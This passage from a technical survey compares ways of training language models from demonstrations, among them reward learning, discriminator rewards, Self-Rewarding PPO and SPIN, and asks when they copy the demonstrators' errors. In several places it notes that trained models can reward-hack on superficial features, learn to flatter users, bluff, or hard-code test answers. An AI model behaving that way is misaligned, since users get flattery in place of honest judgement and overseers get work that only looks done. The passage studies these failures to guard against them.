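Another assumption is that no response's probability falls below a fixed minimum. For responses of 50 tokens, this minimum cannot exceed 10^-250, the chance of a uniform guess calculated earlier. The constants in the bound grow as the minimum shrinks, so the bound is uninformative for responses of realistic length.

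### The argument for robustness

Li and colleagues argue that reward learning reduces the mismatch between training and use that teacher forcing creates. It should do so because training includes the model's own responses.

They also argue that reward learning produces a less extreme policy, and they illustrate this with the case of three equally likely responses in which every demonstration shows the third. SFT drives the third response's probability to 1 and the others to 0. For the two-level problem, Li and colleagues assume that rewards must lie between 0 and R. The best reward function then gives R to the third response and 0 to the others, and the policy formula gives

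$$\pi(y_3)=\frac{e^{R/\beta}}{2+e^{R/\beta}},\qquad \pi(y_1)=\pi(y_2)=\frac{1}{2+e^{R/\beta}}$$

When R/β is 2, the third response has a probability of 0.787 and each of the others has a probability of 0.107. The table in their paper has a 2 instead of a 1 in the numerator for the undemonstrated responses, which would make the probabilities add up to 1.21.

Li and colleagues say this restraint is useful when the pretrained model already has valuable knowledge. If the third response were a mistake, SFT would make the model repeat it every time, whereas the two-level solution would give one of the other responses about a fifth of the time.

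This result depends on the bound R. The third response's probability is 0.987 when R/β is 5 and 0.9999 when it is 10. Li and colleagues set β to 0.1 in their experiments, so rewards between 0 and 1 would give an R/β of 10. Neither algorithm, as they describe it, includes a step that caps the reward. A low bound would also limit how often the model follows good demonstrations, to only 79% of the time when R/β is 2. A developer could get a similar effect from SFT by stopping training early, before the third response's probability reaches 1.

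They also argue that contrasting demonstrations with the model's own responses teaches it to tell better responses from worse ones. They trained models on only the preferred responses from a preference dataset, then compared the probabilities of preferred and rejected responses to new prompts. RFT and IRFT made the preferred responses more likely than the rejected ones, while SFT did the opposite.

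Benechehab, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *From Data to Rewards*, solve a simpler two-level problem exactly, which shows how a learned reward can respond to noise. In their problem the data are numbers scattered around a trend in a bell curve with standard deviation s. The reward is −U times the squared distance between the model's output and the recorded value, and the model also earns a bonus, weighted by λ, for varied outputs. The best penalty is

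$$U=\frac{\lambda}{2s^{2}}$$

The penalty in the learned reward shrinks as the data get noisier, falling to a quarter if the standard deviation doubles. But the optimal policy for this reward still reproduces the noise, with the same average and spread as the data, as a model trained by maximum likelihood would.

### Alignment from demonstrations

A reward model that learns to tell demonstrations from the language model's own responses may rely on differences unrelated to quality. Sun and van der Schaar (2024) designed the method in *InverseRLignment*, alignment from demonstrations, to address this problem.

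SFT minimises the KL divergence from the demonstrators to the policy, which is large if the policy gives a low probability to anything the demonstrators often write. The reverse divergence is large if the policy often writes things that the demonstrators seldom would. Minimising the reverse divergence lets a model of limited capacity concentrate on some of the demonstrators' typical responses and ignore others.

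The difficulty is that the reverse divergence requires the probability that the demonstrators would have written each of the model's responses, which nobody knows. A discriminator, a classifier trained to tell demonstrations from the model's responses, can estimate what is missing. If it sees equal numbers of each, the best possible discriminator gives a response y a probability of being a demonstration of

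$$D(x,y)=\frac{\pi^{E}(y\mid x)}{\pi^{E}(y\mid x)+\pi(y\mid x)},\qquad\text{so}\qquad \log\frac{D(x,y)}{1-D(x,y)}=\log\frac{\pi^{E}(y\mid x)}{\pi(y\mid x)}$$

The log-ratio on the right can serve as a reward. If the demonstrators are four times as likely as the model to write a response, D is 0.8 and the reward is 1.39.

In standard adversarial training, the developer keeps retraining the discriminator as the policy changes. Sun and van der Schaar consider this too unstable and computationally demanding for language models, so they train the discriminator only once. This makes the choice of training examples more important. GPT-4 wrote their demonstrations, which they used to train GPT-2 and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma. A discriminator could recognise GPT-4's text by its formatting or the verbs it uses most, and a policy could then increase its reward by copying those features without becoming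 more helpful.

Their solution is to leave the demonstrations out of the discriminator's training data. They first fine-tune the model on the demonstrations, then train the discriminator to tell the fine-tuned model's responses from the original model's. Both sets come from versions of the same model, so the differences between them should mostly reflect what SFT taught. To use the reward, they sample several responses to a prompt from the fine-tuned model and keep the highest-scoring one. In their tests, selecting with this reward gave better responses than selecting with rewards trained directly on the demonstrations.

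Sun and van der Schaar's criticism applies to RFT. Li and colleagues started with a policy that had already been through SFT on the larger collection from which they chose the demonstrations. Their reward model therefore learned to tell a fine-tuned model's responses from demonstrations, the pairing that Sun and van der Schaar consider most vulnerable to reward hacking. The two sets are already close in quality, so superficial differences are the easiest way to separate them.

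They assume that the demonstrations are high quality, and their own method does not protect against bad ones. If SFT teaches the model to flatter users, flattery becomes one of the differences between the two versions, and the discriminator will reward it.

#### Limiting what the reward can measure

Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, compare demonstrations directly with the policy's responses, but their discriminator receives only eight numbers for each response. These include a judge model's scores for helpfulness and harmlessness, the response's length and its mix of topics. Without the text itself, the discriminator cannot reward a response for using a particular verb. They also retrain the discriminator as the policy changes, since a fixed one may keep rewarding a feature after the policy matches the demonstrations on it.

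The discriminators were better at telling demonstrations from model responses than at choosing among one model's responses. Given a random demonstration and a random model response, they scored the demonstration higher 83% of the time for responses written for adults and 91% for those written for children. But when Wiliński and colleagues used them to choose the best of 16 responses by one model, the chosen response beat a randomly picked one in only 58% of the comparisons that were not ties. The researchers suspect that the 16 responses were too similar for the choice to matter much.

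The discriminator can also learn to prefer a middling value of a feature, because its formula includes the squares of the eight numbers. This is useful for length, where the demonstrations show how much detail is appropriate. But if the demonstrations were only moderately helpful, the discriminator could penalise a response for being more helpful.

### Self-Rewarding PPO

Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Rewarding PPO*, obtain a reward without training a reward model or a discriminator. They fine-tune a pretrained model on the demonstrations and compare the two versions directly:

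$$\tilde r(x,y)=\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{PT}}(y\mid x)}$$

Here π_PT is the pretrained model and π_SFT is the same model after SFT. A response that SFT made ten times as likely has a reward of 2.3, and one that SFT made half as likely has a reward of −0.69. Sun and van der Schaar's discriminator would also learn this log-ratio if it were perfect. Zhang and colleagues can calculate it exactly because they have both models, though they must run both to score each response.

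They then continue training the SFT model with PPO on this reward. Each response receives its whole reward at the end. When they tried rewarding each token separately, nearly every token earned a reward of zero or more, and the model learned to write longer and longer responses.

The PPO stage needs only prompts, so a developer can add prompts that have no demonstrations. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned on one collection of demonstrations and took the PPO prompts from another. The reward worked better when the SFT data included some of the prompts used for PPO.

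The policy formula shows what this method optimises. With β at 1 and the pretrained model as the reference, the SFT model is already the best policy for this reward. PPO can improve on it only because the reference has changed. If the reference is now the SFT model, as is usual at this stage, the best policy is

$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x)\ \propto\ \pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{PT}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

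Training therefore keeps moving the model in the same direction as SFT. This helps when SFT taught the right behaviour too weakly, but it also amplifies flaws. Suppose the model can either flatter a user or give an honest answer, and SFT on poor demonstrations raised the rate of flattery from 20% to 40%. Zhang and colleagues set β to 0.5 or 0.2, at which the optimal policy would flatter 83% or 99% of the time, respectively. Their training was short and used a very low learning rate, so their models probably stopped well before this optimum.

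Zhang and colleagues warn that the reward may generalise less well to new prompts if the demonstrations are poor or the SFT stage overfits. They expect the same problem with small pretrained models, whose probabilities are unreliable outside familiar subjects.

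## Self-play against the model's earlier outputs

*Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2024) introduced self-play fine-tuning (SPIN), a way to keep improving a model on a dataset after further SFT on it has stopped helping. SPIN needs no judge or preference data, because it always treats the demonstration as better than the model's own earlier response.

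### The two players

Chen and colleagues describe SPIN as a game between two versions of one model. The opponent is the model as the previous round left it, π_t, and it writes a response y' to each prompt. The main player is a scoring function f that should give demonstrations high scores and the opponent's responses low ones. Training looks for the f that minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ell\big(f(x,y)-f(x,y')\big)\big],\qquad \ell(z)=\log(1+e^{-z})$$

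The loss ℓ falls as the gap in scores widens, but it flattens out. If training directly maximised the gap, the scores of the opponent's responses could fall without limit.

The opponent then changes to earn higher scores from f, with a penalty β for drifting from π_t. This is the objective of preference training again, so the best new opponent is proportional to π_t(y|x) e^{f(x,y)/β}. Chen and colleagues avoid training a second model by restricting f to a particular form:

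$$f(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)}$$

With this f, π_t cancels and the best new opponent is π_θ itself. Updating the opponent therefore only means copying the parameters that the main player has just learned. The loss for a round is

$$L_{\mathrm{SPIN}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\ell\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y'\mid x)}{\pi_t(y'\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

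This is the DPO loss, with the demonstration as the preferred response and the model's own response as the rejected one.

Li and colleagues reached the same loss from reward learning. When IRFT generates responses only once, the starting model generates them and also serves as the reference model. The quantity u in IRFT's loss is then the difference between SPIN's two log-ratios, apart from the factor β. Li and colleagues also equate two rounds of IRFT with two rounds of SPIN, but this holds only if IRFT replaces its reference model whenever it generates new responses, because SPIN always measures log-ratios from the latest model.

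### One round on one prompt

One prompt in Chen and colleagues' data is a question about the most popular form of transport among commuters in Southampton. The demonstration answer is buses, with a disclaimer that the respondent has no current data. Before SPIN, the model answered that 55% of commuters use cars, 23% use public transport, 12% use bikes and 10% walk. Chen and colleagues suspect that it made up these figures.

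At the start of the round π_θ equals π_t, so both log-ratios are zero and the loss is log 2, or 0.69. Each update raises the log-probability of the demonstration and lowers that of the model's answer, with a weight that shrinks as it does in IRFT. Suppose the demonstration has become twice as likely and the model's answer a quarter as likely. The log-ratios are then 0.69 and −1.39. Chen and colleagues set β to 0.1 for most rounds, which makes the scaled gap 0.21, and the weight has fallen only from 0.5 to 0.45. For the weight to reach 0.05, the probability of the demonstration relative to the model's answer would have to grow by a factor of about six trillion. If both responses have 50 tokens, it would be enough for the probability of each token in the demonstration to rise by about a third and that of each token in the model's answer to fall by about a quarter.

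After training, the model said it had no access to the latest statistics and named public transport as the most popular way to travel in Southampton. It no longer gave the suspicious percentages or claimed that most people drive. The loss depends only on which response came from the dataset, so it would have pushed the model away from that claim whether or not it was true.

The new model then answers the prompts again, and its answers become the rejected responses for the next round. Chen and colleagues ran four rounds with 50,000 prompts. From the second round on, they also kept the responses from the previous round. The demonstrations were dialogues from UltraChat, which OpenAI models wrote, although Chen and colleagues call them human data.

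### Where training stops

Chen and colleagues prove that, if some setting of the parameters reproduces the demonstrators' distribution π^E exactly, SPIN converges only when the model's distribution π_t equals π^E. At that point, no other model has a lower loss. Whenever π_t differs from π^E, there is a value of β at which another model has a lower loss, so training can continue.

The first half follows from symmetry. When the two distributions are equal, any pair of responses is equally likely in either order. A change that creates a gap of m for one order creates a gap of −m for the other, and ℓ(m) + ℓ(−m) is never less than 2ℓ(0). For the second half, Chen and colleagues compare π_t with a model that matches π^E. For small β, the matching model has the lower loss, by an amount proportional to β times the sum of the KL divergences in both directions. That sum is positive whenever the distributions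 differ.

SPIN therefore has the same target as SFT. Suppose 80% of the demonstrations for a kind of prompt are good and 20% are bad, and the model's own responses are split the same way. SPIN then pairs a good demonstration with a bad model response 16% of the time, and a bad demonstration with a good model response equally often, so their opposing effects on the model cancel. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed target "inherently imposes a ceiling on the performance" of the model.

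They also work out where a single round leads if training finds the exact minimum:

$$\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x)\ \propto\ \pi_t(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi^{E}(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

The model reaches π^E in one round when β is 1, moves only part of the way when β is larger, and overshoots when β is smaller. Taking logarithms shows that each exact round multiplies the model's log-odds error, relative to π^E, by 1 − 1/β, so repeated exact rounds converge only if β is above 0.5. At 0.1 the factor is −9, and the error would grow ninefold and change sign every round. This is why the theorem, which identifies where SPIN can stop, does not guarantee that SPIN gets there. Chen and colleagues used very low learning rates and two epochs per round, which presumably kept the model far from each round's exact minimum, and they raised β to 5 in the last round.

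### When the model's answer is better

*Dynamic Noise Preference Optimization* (Yang, Le and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from UltraChat in which a user asks for a detailed review of a recently bought item of clothing. The full demonstration is "I am incapable of purchasing clothes or reviewing them." After one round of SPIN, the model writes about the fit, fabric and colour of a blue blouse. Anyone who wanted a sample review would prefer the model's answer, though a strict reader might prefer the refusal because the model has never bought a blouse. SPIN labels the refusal as the winner and trains the model to make the review less likely.

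SFT also raises the probability of the refusal, but its loss has no separate term that penalizes the review. Suppose the model writes the review 60% of the time, the refusal 10% and some other acceptable answer 30%, and treat each response as a single choice with its own logit. SFT on the refusal raises the refusal's logit with a gradient of size 0.9 and lowers the review's with a gradient of size 0.6. The review's gradient exists only because probabilities must add up to one, and it shrinks as the review becomes rarer, falling to 0.06 when the model writes the review 6% of the time.

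If the model's response for this pair was the review, SPIN raises the refusal's logit and lowers the review's by the same amount, leaving the third answer's logit unchanged. The review remains the rejected response for the whole round, so SPIN keeps lowering its logit as strongly as it raises the refusal's, even after the model has almost stopped writing the review. As with IRFT, the average update differs from SFT's only once the model has changed from the version that wrote the responses.

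Training the model away from its own answer helps when that answer is worse than the demonstration, as when the model invents statistics. It does the most harm when the model is already better than its demonstrations. If the model gives the good response 95% of the time and the demonstrations do so 80% of the time, 19% of pairs set a bad demonstration against a good response, and only 4% set a good demonstration against a bad response. With β at 1, a round of SPIN optimized exactly would bring the model back down to 80%.

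SPIN has no signal for correcting a flaw that is equally common in the demonstrations and the model's outputs. It usually starts from a model already fine-tuned on the same demonstrations. If that model learned to flatter users as often as the demonstrators do, flattery is equally common in the preferred responses, which are the demonstrations, and the rejected ones, which the model generated.

Demonstrations that are worse than the model's own responses may be common. Yang and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini compare UltraChat's demonstrations with a 7-billion-parameter model's responses in each round of SPIN. It rated about 30% of the model's responses as equal to or better than the demonstration. They treat all of these as mislabelled pairs, which overstates the problem somewhat, because neither response is better in a tie.

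The share can be much higher when the model is stronger. In *Direct Nash Optimization* (2024), the teacher, GPT-4 Turbo, writes a response to each prompt and also rates the responses of the model in training. By the third round, the model's response beat the teacher's in more than 64% of the training pairs. In a variant that accepted only pairs the teacher won, 9,900 pairs remained after the second round, whereas SPIN would have created about 100,000 automatically. Some of the missing pairs were probably dropped because the method discards pairs with similar ratings.

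### Regularised SPIN

SPIN's performance can be unstable from round to round. Alami, Abubaker and colleagues (2024) looked for ways to stabilize it in *Investigating Regularization of Self-Play Language Models*. They noticed that the official SPIN code draws rejected responses evenly from the two latest models, although the published algorithm uses only the latest one.

Their first change adds a penalty for drifting from the base model, the one that SPIN started from. In each round, the usual divergence from the latest model becomes

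$$\alpha\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_t)+(1-\alpha)\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{base}})$$

This has the same effect as replacing the reference model in SPIN's loss with a blend proportional to π_t^α π_base^{1−α}. Alami and colleagues set α to 0.95, because below 0.8 the model stayed too close to the base model to improve much.

The second change extends the mixing trick in the official code by drawing the rejected responses evenly from all the earlier models, an idea from game theory called fictitious play. A single unusual round then has less influence on what the next model learns to avoid.

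Both changes address abrupt drift, and neither questions the demonstrations, which still win every pair. The extra penalty does shift the resting point slightly towards the base model. Putting the blended reference into the formula for an exact round, with rejected responses from the latest model only, gives a resting point proportional to

$$\big(\pi^{E}\,\pi_{\mathrm{base}}^{(1-\alpha)\beta}\big)^{1/(1+(1-\alpha)\beta)}$$

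Suppose the demonstrators flatter the user 40% of the time and the base model does so 10% of the time. With α at 0.95 and β at 1, the model would settle at about 38%. A smaller α would protect more against bad demonstrations, but the model would also learn less from good ones.

### T-SPIN: a third response

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Triplets Better Than Pairs*, trace SPIN's instability to a different cause. If the model's response is identical to the demonstration, the two log-ratios cancel and the loss is log 2 for any parameters. They argue that as the model improves, more of the training signal disappears in this way, and all models end up with the same loss.

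The algebra is right for identical responses, but two long responses are seldom identical even when they come from the same distribution. Chen and colleagues proved that the current model is a minimum of the loss when the distributions match, not that the loss is flat. Yang and colleagues' measurements also fit the explanation poorly. After the first round of SPIN, their model's responses hardly changed from one round to the next, yet the responses' log-probabilities remained far from those of the demonstrations.

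Wang and colleagues' method, T-SPIN, adds a third response, y_0, which the initial model writes once before training begins. The loss is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\ell\big(\beta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\beta\log\pi_\theta(y'\mid x)\big)+w\,\ell\big(\beta\log\pi_\theta(y'\mid x)-\beta\log\pi_\theta(y_0\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

The first term favours the demonstration over the latest model's response. The second favours the latest model's response over the initial model's, so it still provides a training signal when the latest model's response no longer differs from the demonstration. Wang and colleagues set β to 1. The weight w is zero in the first round, when y' and y_0 come from the same model, and 0.1 afterwards.

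T-SPIN also drops the reference model, because SPIN's comparison with that model can give an unlikely response a high score. Suppose the probability of the refusal to review clothes rises from 1% to 2%, and that of the blouse review falls from 60% to 30%. SPIN's score now favours the refusal, but the model still writes the review 15 times as often. Wang and colleagues found that in nearly half of their examples, the demonstration had a higher score than the model's response but a lower probability. T-SPIN uses the log-probability as the score, so a higher score always means a more likely response.

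This removes a small protection against bad demonstrations. Under SPIN, the loss can become low while the model still assigns a higher probability to its own better answer. T-SPIN keeps raising the demonstration's relative probability until it is the more probable response. Length also matters, because each extra token lowers a response's log-probability. A one-line refusal used as a demonstration may already be more probable than the model's long review, so T-SPIN gives the pair little weight, but a long bad demonstration can receive nearly full weight.

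The added term relies on the latest model being better than the initial one. If earlier rounds taught the model to flatter users, the added term rewards it for flattering them more than the initial model did. Self-Rewarding PPO has a similar weakness, since it rewards whatever SFT made more likely.

In *SPACE*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) address the vanishing gap with a loss that classifies each response separately as a demonstration or the model's own output. When the two responses are identical, this loss is lowest if the model leaves their probability unchanged, so it doesn't become flat. They prove that the optimum is again the demonstrators' distribution, including its flaws.

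### Letting the model's answer win

Self-play can protect a model from demonstrations worse than its own outputs only if the demonstration doesn't always win. In Yang and colleagues' method, a stronger model scores both responses before each round, and the higher-scoring one becomes the winner. The blouse review would then beat the refusal, so training would make the review more likely. The method also adds trainable noise to the reference model's scores for the losing responses, to keep the model from stalling.

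*Direct Nash Optimization* also allows pairs in which the model's response beats the teacher's. Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026) rebuilt that method in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* and found that accepting only pairs in which the teacher's response won lowered the final win rate by several points. They ran each version once, and GPT-4o was both the teacher and the final judge.

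These methods depend on the judge. If the judge shares an error with the demonstrators, it will still prefer responses that contain that error. A developer with a good judge could also use it to filter the data before SFT, but relabelling uses more of the data, because a prompt with a bad demonstration can still supply a training pair when the model has written a better response.

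## When these objectives can do better than their data

Without a judge, reward learning and self-play can use only the demonstrations and the model they start from. Li and colleagues nevertheless described their reward-learning algorithms as robust to low-quality data. The algorithms can be robust at the optimum only if something prevents the reward or the policy from fitting the demonstrations exactly.

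### An unrestricted reward copies the errors

In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), any policy π that gives probability only to responses the reference model can produce is the best policy for some reward. One such reward is IRFT's log-ratio, β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)). Under this reward, the reference model's probabilities cancel in the policy formula, π_ref(y|x) e^{r(x,y)/β}, which leaves π. If the developer allows any function as a reward, searching over rewards therefore amounts to searching over policies, and the search ends where SFT does, at a policy that matches the demonstrators, including their errors.

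Suppose 80% of the demonstrations for a prompt give a good response and 20% give a bad one. The reference model gives the good response a probability of 50%, the bad one 1%, and a third response, which nobody demonstrated, 49%. The reward that reproduces the demonstrations is 0.47β for the good response and 3.0β for the bad one. The bad response gets more because its probability has to rise twentyfold, from 1% to 20%, while the good response's only has to rise from 50% to 80%. An unrestricted reward therefore measures how the demonstrators differ from the reference model rather than the quality of the response.

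Several researchers have derived versions of this equivalence. In *Implicit Reward as the Bridge*, Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) use the relation between rewards and policies to derive SFT as a special case of learning an implicit reward. In *Beyond Imitation*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) prove that SFT is equivalent to inverse Q-learning, an IRL method that learns a score for each possible next token, as long as the objective has no extra penalty on the reward.

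Li, Vu and colleagues also recover a reward from an SFT model by comparing its token probabilities with those of a checkpoint saved halfway through training. When they changed the multiplier in one solution to an overtime-pay problem from 1.2 to 2.2, the wrong digit received a low reward. This reward can expose mistakes that are rare in the demonstrations. If the annotators had used the wrong multiplier throughout, the second half of training would probably have made that multiplier more likely, and the reward would have favoured it.

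Self-play also targets the demonstrators' distribution, since SPIN stops updating the model only when the model matches that distribution. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves that a variant of SPIN with a linear loss and fresh samples has the same average update as SFT, as IRFT would with its exact gradient.

These results describe the optimum or the average update. A real training run may stop well short of the optimum and so copy fewer errors from the data, as SFT can when stopped early.

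### What a limit on the reward can do

In their example with three responses, Li and colleagues assumed that every reward lies between 0 and R. If we apply the same limit to the 80/20 demonstrations and set R/β to 2, no reward can raise the ratio of two responses' probabilities to more than e², or about 7.4, times its value under the reference model.

Raising a response's reward improves the objective as long as the demonstrators give that response more often than the model does. Each reward therefore stops changing when the model gives the response as often as the demonstrators do, unless the reward reaches 0 or R first. The table shows the resulting policy for two reference models.

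| Response | Share of demonstrations | Uniform reference | Resulting policy | Reference that disfavours the bad response | Resulting policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 80% | 33.3% | 70.5% | 50% | 80.0% |
| Bad | 20% | 33.3% | 20.0% | 1% | 2.6% |
| Never shown | 0% | 33.3% | 9.5% | 49% | 17.4% |

With the uniform reference, the good response reaches the maximum reward and the response never shown stays at zero, so their weights are 7.39 and 1, respectively. The bad response needs a weight of 2.10 to reach its 20% share, which is well below the maximum. The restriction therefore moves probability from the good response to the one never shown, and the bad response remains exactly as common as in the demonstrations.

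With the other reference model, the bad response reaches the maximum reward, but its weight is only 0.01 × 7.39, or 0.074. The response never shown keeps a weight of 0.49, and the good response ends with a weight of 2.26, which is 80% of the total. The bad response ends up at 2.6% instead of 20%. It stays rare because the reference model already gave it a low probability and the reward can increase its weight only by a limited factor. Whether users benefit also depends on the response never shown, which now appears 17.4% of the time and may be good or bad.

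The same limit also reduces what the policy learns from good demonstrations when the reference model is wrong. Suppose the reference model gives the good response a probability of 1%, the bad one 50% and the third 49%. Even if 80% of the demonstrations show the good response, the resulting policy gives it only 6.9% of the time and the bad one 47.0%. Dynamic Fine-Tuning has the same weakness.

A looser limit removes the protection. With the reference model that gives the bad response 1% of the time, the optimal policy gives it 15% of the time when R/β is 5 and almost exactly 20% of the time when R/β is 10. Li and colleagues' β implies an R/β of 10 for rewards between 0 and 1.

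The reference model's training also matters. If the model has already learned the 80/20 split from SFT on the same demonstrations, as the starting model for SPIN usually has, a reward of zero everywhere reproduces the data and the limit has no effect. A pretrained model that has not been trained on the demonstrations can be a more independent check, but only on errors that were uncommon in its pretraining text.

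A developer can also limit how far SFT moves the model. Wang and colleagues point out that the reference model drops out of the SFT gradient, so nothing in the objective keeps the policy near its starting point. They compensated with a lower learning rate and got better models after later preference training. They did not test this on deliberately bad demonstrations.

### Rewards that are easier to learn than policies

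A reward model may also be restricted in practice because it learns simple rules more easily than complicated ones. Swamy and colleagues make this argument mainly for preference training, and say that similar arguments apply to SFT.

They prove that learning a reward model first, then optimizing the policy against it, leads to the same policy as fitting the preferences directly, provided that reward models and policies can express the same functions and training finds the exact optimum. In practice, learning a reward first often works better, even though a reward model cannot contain more information about people's preferences than its training data does, and sampling from the policy adds none.

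To study the gap, they trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts. They trained one group directly on preference pairs with DPO. For the other, they trained a reward model on the same pairs, used it to rank 25 new summaries of each post, and then ran DPO on the best and worst summaries. The second group's win rate, as judged by GPT-4o, was 10 to 12 points higher. Nearly tripling the number of prompts for the new summaries made almost no difference, so the extra text alone does not explain the gain.

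Their preferred explanation is that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. In their maze example, the reward can be a single rule about reaching the exit without passing through walls, whereas the policy must give the right direction at every position. A reward model that learns a simple rule limits the search to policies that are optimal for simple rewards. They prove that training on the reward is then equivalent to fitting the data within that smaller set of policies, assuming the policy can reproduce the reward's optimum exactly.

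If this explanation is right, the gain should disappear when judging is no easier than writing, and it did in two tests. With two-word summaries, learning a reward first improved the win rate by at most about one point. The gain also vanished when the researchers scored summaries by their overlap with a human-written reference, because judging a summary would then require knowing the reference text, and copying that text would be easy. The gain should also vanish with unlimited data, but there was too little data to test this.

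The maze used by Swamy and colleagues suggests how a simple reward could help with bad demonstrations, although they did not study them. If several demonstrators take wrong turns in different places and all reach the exit, a reward for reaching the exit explains most of what they did without encoding the wrong turns. If the reward also favours speed, a policy trained on it could take a shorter route than any of the demonstrators. But if every demonstrator stops one room short of the exit, the simplest reward is for reaching that room.

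A preference for simple rewards should help most against scattered errors, because many systematic errors are at least as simple as the correct behaviour. For example, "praise the user's plan" is a shorter rule than "assess the plan honestly", and adding each column without carrying is simpler than correct addition.

The argument also gives more reason to expect a benefit from RFT than from IRFT or SPIN. RFT trains a separate model that scores whole responses, so it could benefit from a simple reward. In IRFT and SPIN, the reward is a ratio of the policy's own probabilities. Swamy and colleagues argue that learning such a reward is as hard as learning the policy, because learning one amounts to learning the other. Their explanation therefore gives little reason to expect IRFT or SPIN to ignore errors that SFT copies.

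### Models that cannot represent the demonstrator

The equivalence argument assumes that the model can match the demonstrators. In *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?*, Zhang, Gai and colleagues (2026) study the case where it cannot. They compare SFT with on-policy distillation, in which the student model writes responses and learns from the probabilities an expert model assigns to them.

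Zhang and colleagues found that SFT was enough when the student could represent the expert. They made each expert by applying reinforcement learning to a base model, then trained a fresh copy of the base model on the expert's responses. On the number puzzle Countdown and two sets of mathematics problems, SFT matched the expert's accuracy, and on-policy distillation was neither more accurate nor faster. SFT fell well short of the expert when the demonstrations came from a source the student could not represent, such as a much larger model.

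One of their theorems shows how SFT can fail even if the expert never makes a mistake. Suppose an expert nearly always gives a correct response that is too difficult for the student. The student can produce only two other responses, one right and one wrong, and the expert gives the right one once in 1,000 times. A student limited to a fixed set of demonstrations would need on the order of 1,000 to find out which response to learn. A student that can query the expert's probabilities can try both responses and see that the expert assigns the wrong one zero probability.

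On-policy distillation can fail too, because the expert may prefer responses for reasons other than quality. Zhang and colleagues split the training signal, a function f of the expert's probability, into three parts:

$$f\big(\pi^{E}(y\mid x)\big)=\alpha\,r(x,y)+h(x,y)+b(x)$$

Here r is the true reward, α measures how strongly the signal reflects it, h contains the expert's other preferences, and b depends only on the prompt. Let ε be how far the student's policy falls short of the best score on the training signal. The condition is that no student policy within ε of that best score can gain more than δ from h relative to a good reference policy. The student's true reward is then at most (ε + δ)/α below the reference policy's.

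They illustrate this with a student that aims at points on a plane and earns a reward of 1 for landing on or above the horizontal axis. The expert aims two units to the left and two units up, with some random scatter. A student that can move only up and down learns to aim two units up and succeeds 97.7% of the time. Another student can aim only along a diagonal, where moving left also means moving down. The closest it can get to the expert's target is the origin, where it succeeds half the time. Neither student can copy the expert, but only the second has to give up height, which determines the reward.

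The choice of teacher can have a similar effect on language models. Zhang and colleagues distilled two 7-billion-parameter experts into the same 1.5-billion-parameter student. The student's score on a mathematics competition rose from 25.0% to 32.8% with one teacher and to 27.1% with the other. An estimate of the bound was lower for the teacher that helped more, as the theory predicts.

Flaws in the demonstrations belong in h. A limited student can therefore outperform a flawed demonstrator if it can learn the useful behaviour but cannot reproduce the flaw. Li and Cai's theorem about linear models has a similar implication. But a model that can follow instructions can usually also flatter, bluff and hard-code test answers, so its limits do little to stop it from learning these flaws.

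Human annotators cannot tell a developer how likely they would have been to write each of the model's responses. RFT and SPIN have only the responses the annotators wrote, and a discriminator can only estimate the missing probabilities, so Zhang and colleagues' guarantee does not apply directly to either method.

### Combining several flawed demonstrators

A dataset with several demonstrators contains further information if they make different mistakes. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, use this to rule out rewards. For each demonstrator k, the developer declares a number ε_k, the most by which that demonstrator falls short of the best possible policy. A reward r remains a candidate only if

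$$\max_{\pi}V_r(\pi)-V_r(\pi_k)\le\varepsilon_k\quad\text{for every }k$$

where V_r(π) is the average reward that policy π earns under r.

Suppose three translators work on leases, patents and wills in equal numbers. The first always mistranslates leases, the second patents and the third wills, but they get everything else right. If a correct translation earns 1 and a wrong one 0, each translator averages one third below a perfect score, so the developer sets every limit ε_k to 1/3. Suppose another reward gives 1 to the first translator's mistaken leases and 0 to correct ones, but scores patents and wills correctly. The first translator gets a perfect score under this reward. The second loses one third for translating leases correctly and another third for mistranslating patents. The total loss of two thirds exceeds the limit, which rules out this reward.

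If all three translators mistranslate leases in the same way, a reward that favours the mistake raises all their scores, so no constraint can exclude that reward.

Kim and colleagues prove that adding demonstrators can only shrink the set of candidate rewards. They also show that the remaining rewards are close to those that make the best policy optimal if either some mixture of the demonstrators comes close to the best policy and has a low declared shortfall, or the demonstrators' limits together exclude every reward that is badly wrong. Both results assume the declared limits are valid. A limit that is too strict can exclude the correct reward.

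Kim and colleagues' method depends heavily on the limit declared for each demonstrator's shortfall. In one of their proofs, a single demonstrator is almost always right and many others always choose the wrong action. Maximum-entropy IRL, which fits one reward to everyone's behaviour, eventually learns a reward that favours the majority's choice, even if it treats the majority as less reliable. In Kim and colleagues' method, the bad demonstrators have a declared limit of 1, the largest possible shortfall, so their data rule nothing out, however many there are. The developer therefore has to know roughly whom to trust, whereas REALM tried to learn this from the labels.

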